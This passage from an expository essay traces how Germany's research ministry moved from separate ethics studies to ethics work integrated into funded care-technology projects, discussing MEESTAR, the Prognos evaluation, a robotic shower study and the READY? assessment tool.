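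Some of the 12 conflicts are clashes of goals that no general rule can settle, and do not tip in this sense. One concerns whether a system is a medical or a lifestyle product. Many people take an interest in assistive technology only when they urgently need help. Starting earlier would be better, while they can still learn the functions and give informed consent. But their need is then not yet clear enough for a medical indication, and without one the insurers will not pay. The woman in the example received her system too late to consent to it. A few years earlier she could have consented, but would have had to buy it herself. Manzeschke and colleagues want service providers to work on this gap with the people affected, although service providers do not decide what the insurers cover.

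## From separate ethics studies to ethics inside funded projects, 2013–2026

BMBF ended the brochure summarising its four accompanying studies with a change of policy. In a new funding priority, "Mensch-Technik-Interaktion für den demografischen Wandel" (human-technology interaction for demographic change), it wanted ethical, legal and social questions to be considered in every technical project, from conception through selection to execution. It called this integrated research.

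Previously, a consortium could finish designing a sensor floor before Manzeschke's team had written anything. Under the new arrangement, applicants would think about the resident's privacy while drafting their proposal, the ministry would consider it when choosing between proposals, and the project partners would keep working on it while the engineers built the floor.

### The ministry's three reasons

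BMBF concluded from the accompanying studies that ethical, legal and social aspects are essential to the success of research projects in this field, and that innovations that consider them have better chances in the market. It therefore concluded that projects should address these aspects as early as possible.

All three are about success. In the introduction to the same brochure, the ministry gives another reason, that technology should promote people's self-determination and quality of life and not restrict them. The two kinds of reason usually support the same decisions, but not always. Worried relatives might well buy a camera for a parent's bedroom, and good sales would not make the camera acceptable.

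There is some evidence for the first conclusion. Barbara Steiner of BruderhausDiakonie Reutlingen said that without the tools for recording user acceptance, her project would not have come nearly as close to its goals. BMBF also reports that advice from specialist lawyers clarified the projects' legal position and improved their development work. The first view comes from a participant and the second from the funder, and neither concerns ethics. On ethics, the ministry could cite only the trials at the end of 2012, which were too recent to show whether a project had succeeded because of them.

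The market claim has less evidence to support it. None of the four summaries compares products whose developers had considered such questions with products whose developers had not. The studies could hardly have made that comparison, since the first 18 projects were only finishing in 2012. The economic study came closest, but it estimated what households would pay for assistive systems in general. The gap it found between potential and willingness to pay is a good reason to ask people what they want, but it does not show that an ethics workshop would narrow the gap.

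A better argument for the claim came later from the German parliament's office of technology assessment. *Wege zu verantwortungsvoller Forschung und Entwicklung im Bereich der Pflegerobotik* (paths to responsible research and development in care robotics; Kehl, 2018) compares the robotic seal Paro with robot vacuum cleaners. The two are at about the same technical level, yet vacuum cleaners sell in the millions and only about 50 German nursing homes use Paro. Kehl concludes that care robots have so far offered too little benefit because developers followed what was technically possible and paid too little attention to what users needed.

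That is an argument for starting with users. But Kehl also points out that a need is an empirical fact, so nobody can derive what ought to happen from it, and that economists often define needs by what people will pay for. Research on users may therefore improve sales without answering the ethical questions.

The ministry knew from its own late study what starting ethics work late looked like, but it did not yet have results from projects that had started it early.

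### When the requirement began

By January 2013, though, some projects were probably already working under the new rule. According to the 2019 evaluation by Prognos, work on ethical, legal and social questions first became binding with the call on assisted care, which the evaluation dates to 2011. It also places this call after two small programmes, one for municipal advice centres and one for older volunteers who teach their peers about technology. That order is inconsistent with its own dates, since it says the ministry issued the rules for both programmes in 2013.

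If the evaluators are right about the call and wrong only about the order, the ministry was demanding such work before Manzeschke's team began its study in January 2012. In that case, the announcement a year later named and extended an existing practice, and MEESTAR gave project partners a way to meet a demand they already faced.

It is unclear whether any call required or recommended MEESTAR. Prognos describes the rule as a duty to address the questions and names no method. The evaluators credit the model with great influence on the field "to this day", but do not count the projects that used it. Even a high count would not show that calls required or recommended it, because a consortium that had to do something about ethics had good reason to choose a published model the ministry had paid for.

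The approach carried over into later programmes. Under "Pflegeinnovationen 2020" (care innovations 2020), the ministry spent about 43 million euros between 2015 and 2019 on 28 joint projects in dementia care, support for family and professional carers, and intensive and palliative care. According to Kehl, integrated research also underlies the 2015 programme "Technik zum Menschen bringen" (bringing technology to people), and with it all the ministry's care-related funding. He found the concept still rather vague about what projects should do.

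### What the projects did with it

Prognos surveyed grant recipients online and received 205 replies, a response rate of nearly 44%. Only about 10% of respondents said that their part of a project had not dealt with ethical, legal or social questions. The usual method was a joint workshop, which 76% reported, while 34% worked with an advisory board. Most of these exchanges were about fundamental questions. The partners discussed whether people would accept the technology, how to handle personal data, and how safe users were and felt. They spent less time on changing social roles or on the liability of whoever would later run the system.

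Nearly every project had thus addressed ethics, but the survey could not measure how thoroughly. A project that held a one-afternoon workshop could give the same answer as one that worked on ethics continuously for three years. The evaluators concede that their data cannot show whether projects worked on the questions intensively and continuously, or whether the results were used in the technical development. In the same summary, they nevertheless conclude that the ministry implemented integrated research consistently, which the evidence supports less well than it supports their concession.

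Projects also often seem to have involved the people concerned late. They involved users most often when testing prototypes, and some developed the technology first. Prognos suspects that this contributed to the trouble many projects had with acceptance, because little in a design can still change by then. These projects were supposed to avoid this problem, which is an instance of Collingridge's dilemma.

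By 2019, the funded systems had also fallen short of the market success the ministry hoped for. Many needed further development when the funding ended, follow-up money was hard to find, and the rules on what insurers cover were an obstacle. Respondents with finished projects were also less optimistic than those with running projects. Among those whose projects aimed to keep people in need of care independent, 62% with running projects expected a large effect on well-being, but only 33% with finished projects reported one. These results don't refute the claim that ethics work improves market chances, because projects without it might have done even worse.

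Prognos recommended that future applicants submit a detailed plan for continuous work on ethical, legal and social questions. It also proposed a methods workshop with an outside trainer at the start of each project, and a shared platform for checklists and data protection plans so that no project would have to start from nothing.

### A robotic shower

MEESTAR also spread beyond the German programme. The English edition of March 2015 made it usable in international projects. In 2016 Weber published an extension, MEESTAR², in which he stressed that the dimensions can differ in importance and can conflict.

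I-SUPPORT, a European project to build a robotic shower for older and disabled people, used the English edition. The shower was to have a motorised chair that helps users sit down and stand up, and a soft robotic arm that they control by speech, gesture or remote control. *A robotic shower system* (Klein and Schlömer, 2017) describes four focus groups with 14 older adults and 9 professional caregivers. The participants judged the shower from computer images and a non-working model, with the arm mounted on cardboard.

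The researchers changed the model considerably. They suspected that its seven dimensions, devised mainly for sensor systems, would not matter equally in a shower and might leave out other issues. In the first three groups, each participant therefore received three adhesive dots to place on the most important dimensions, instead of assigning stages of concern. The groups could also add concerns of their own. After one of MEESTAR's developers gave the researchers a workshop, they held a fourth group of nursing home residents, who assigned stages but considered only the individual level.

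The 20 people in the first three groups placed 57 dots.

| Dimension | 11 older adults | 9 caregivers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-determination | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Safety | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Privacy | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Self-understanding | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Justice | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Care | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Participation | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Self-determination came first for the older adults and shared first place with safety for the caregivers. The two groups differed most over self-understanding, which no caregiver gave a dot. For the participants, it included the pleasure of mastering the device and the wish for a design that does not stigmatise its user. With so few people this is only a hint, but it is a practical reason to include older people, because a workshop of caregivers alone might have skipped the subject.

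The dots did not reliably show what people considered essential. The older adults gave safety only three dots, but in discussion they treated it as a condition for using the shower at all.

The discussions were more informative than the ratings. To the researchers' surprise, the older participants liked the idea of a machine that would let them wash themselves, and some preferred it to a human helper for such an intimate task. They wanted to decide when to shower and for how long. The caregivers described what might be lost. While washing someone, they notice skin changes before pressure sores develop, they encourage the person to do small things unaided, and they may be the only people that person talks to all day. Testing the arm would not have revealed these concerns, which supports the decision of Manzeschke's team to judge arrangements instead of devices.

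The fourth group rated all seven dimensions at stage II, meaning ethically sensitive but manageable in practice. Because the ratings are identical, an engineer can learn little from them about what to fix first.

Klein and Schlömer also had practical trouble with the method. The names of the dimensions are not everyday words. The facilitators explained them in simple language, but the definitions seemed to blur as the sessions went on. Three hours was too tiring for some participants, especially those living in the nursing home. The researchers planned to develop a standardised assessment instrument, and to discuss the organisational and societal levels once they had a more advanced prototype.

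### Accompanying research returns

In November 2018 the ministry published a funding guideline for robotic systems in care. Besides the technical projects, the ministry funded BeBeRobot, an accompanying project meant to work out what justifies the use of robots in nursing and to build an assessment tool. The ministry was thus still funding accompanying research alongside integrated research.

By 2025, MEESTAR was "particularly widespread in Germany", according to *READY?* by Lienenbrink, Behrens and colleagues, who used it as one of the reference points for their own tool. They also find that established instruments often keep the discussion rather abstract and cover only parts of the problem.

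READY? has up to eight questions in each of six categories: ethics, care, privacy and law, technology, the institution and its social setting, and costs. An outside moderator takes six to twelve people from a care institution through the questions in no more than four hours. Where possible, the group includes representatives of residents and relatives. For each question, the group agrees on green (nothing to discuss), yellow (acceptable under conditions) or red (not possible at present).

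The tool differs from MEESTAR in two ways. It includes questions about alternatives to robots, which MEESTAR's rating procedure leaves out. Its software also turns the answers into a chart, counting each green answer as one point and each yellow as half a point, whereas Manzeschke's team had rejected numerical results on principle. One hospital participant similarly worried that having only three colours makes it easy to adjust the results to fit what one already thinks.

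Lienenbrink and colleagues tested READY? in spring 2023 with 35 people at four church-affiliated institutions. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 28 thought that the workshop had added significant benefit, at least to some extent, and 26 thought that the tool structured the discussion at least fairly well, but 13 found the questions hard to understand. The researchers had no control group, so they cannot say how the discussions would have gone without the tool. The shower study had no control group either, and BMBF's account of the 2012 trials mentions no comparison. It is still unknown whether a particular structure leads to better decisions than a well-run meeting would.

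### Acceptance or scrutiny

In 2011, before MEESTAR, Christoph Rehmann-Sutter warned that ELSI research could become "a kind of social lubricant" that helps introduce technology without friction. According to Kehl, the reasoning behind this objection is that ELSI research, as an add-on to a publicly funded programme, is too far from the technical work to influence it and too dependent on the programme's money to question it.

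Integrated research addresses half of Rehmann-Sutter's criticism of separate accompanying research, because an ethicist inside a consortium can reach the engineers while they are still designing. The dependence on money remains, and may get worse, because the ethicist is now a partner whose own funding is tied to the project. The Prognos survey gives some support to this worry, since one of the main subjects that partners discussed as ethics was acceptance, which concerns whether people will accept a system rather than whether they should.

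Another dispute is about who makes the ethical judgement. Kehl argues that participants in a MEESTAR workshop judge mainly by their own views, and that the ethicist mediates between them instead of acting as referee. Ethicists therefore lose authority even as ethics becomes part of every project. Lienenbrink and colleagues report a related criticism, that discussions with such instruments do more to balance the interests of those involved than to develop a well-founded ethical position. Their source is a 2020 chapter by Weber, one of MEESTAR's authors.

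Some critics worry about the opposite. In a review, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues criticize approaches based on duties and principles for leading people to assess care robots when they should be reflecting openly on their use. Klein and Schlömer think this criticism could also apply to MEESTAR. They also report Weber's reply that the model belongs to no particular ethical theory and serves to structure a discussion.

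That answer fits the 2012 study's aim of equipping people to judge for themselves, and the shower groups support it, since their open discussions were more useful than their ratings. It is less convincing as a reply to Kehl, because a group that only has to reach agreement can settle on whatever its members find acceptable, and those members seldom include a person with dementia.

Firmer guidelines might help such a group. Kehl points to the conflict between privacy and safety in monitoring people with dementia, which Hartmut Remmers had discussed in a 2016 expert report for the federal government. Kehl finds that existing guidelines, including those of Manzeschke's team, address such conflicts only in very general terms. This is a fair description of the team's 15 guidelines, although the team expected each group to work out its own case.

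Kehl also objects that the funding programmes cover how to use technology in care but never whether to use it. A consortium with a grant to build a robot could conclude that hiring another nurse would be better, but it would then have no project. This limit applies even to WiMi-Care, one of his examples of development led by users' needs. The project, which the ministry funded from 2008 to 2011, aimed to find sensible uses for service robots in nursing homes, so robots had been chosen before anyone on the project studied users' needs.

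The ministry did consult older people about research itself. According to Prognos, it held ten workshops in 2012 and 2014, each with about 20 older people and 10 researchers, and used the results to plan later funding. This goes further than having older people test prototypes, but consulting about 200 of them falls far short of the broad public debate Kehl has in mind. He argues that such a debate must also consider non-technical solutions, and that organising it is a political task that ethicists cannot take over.
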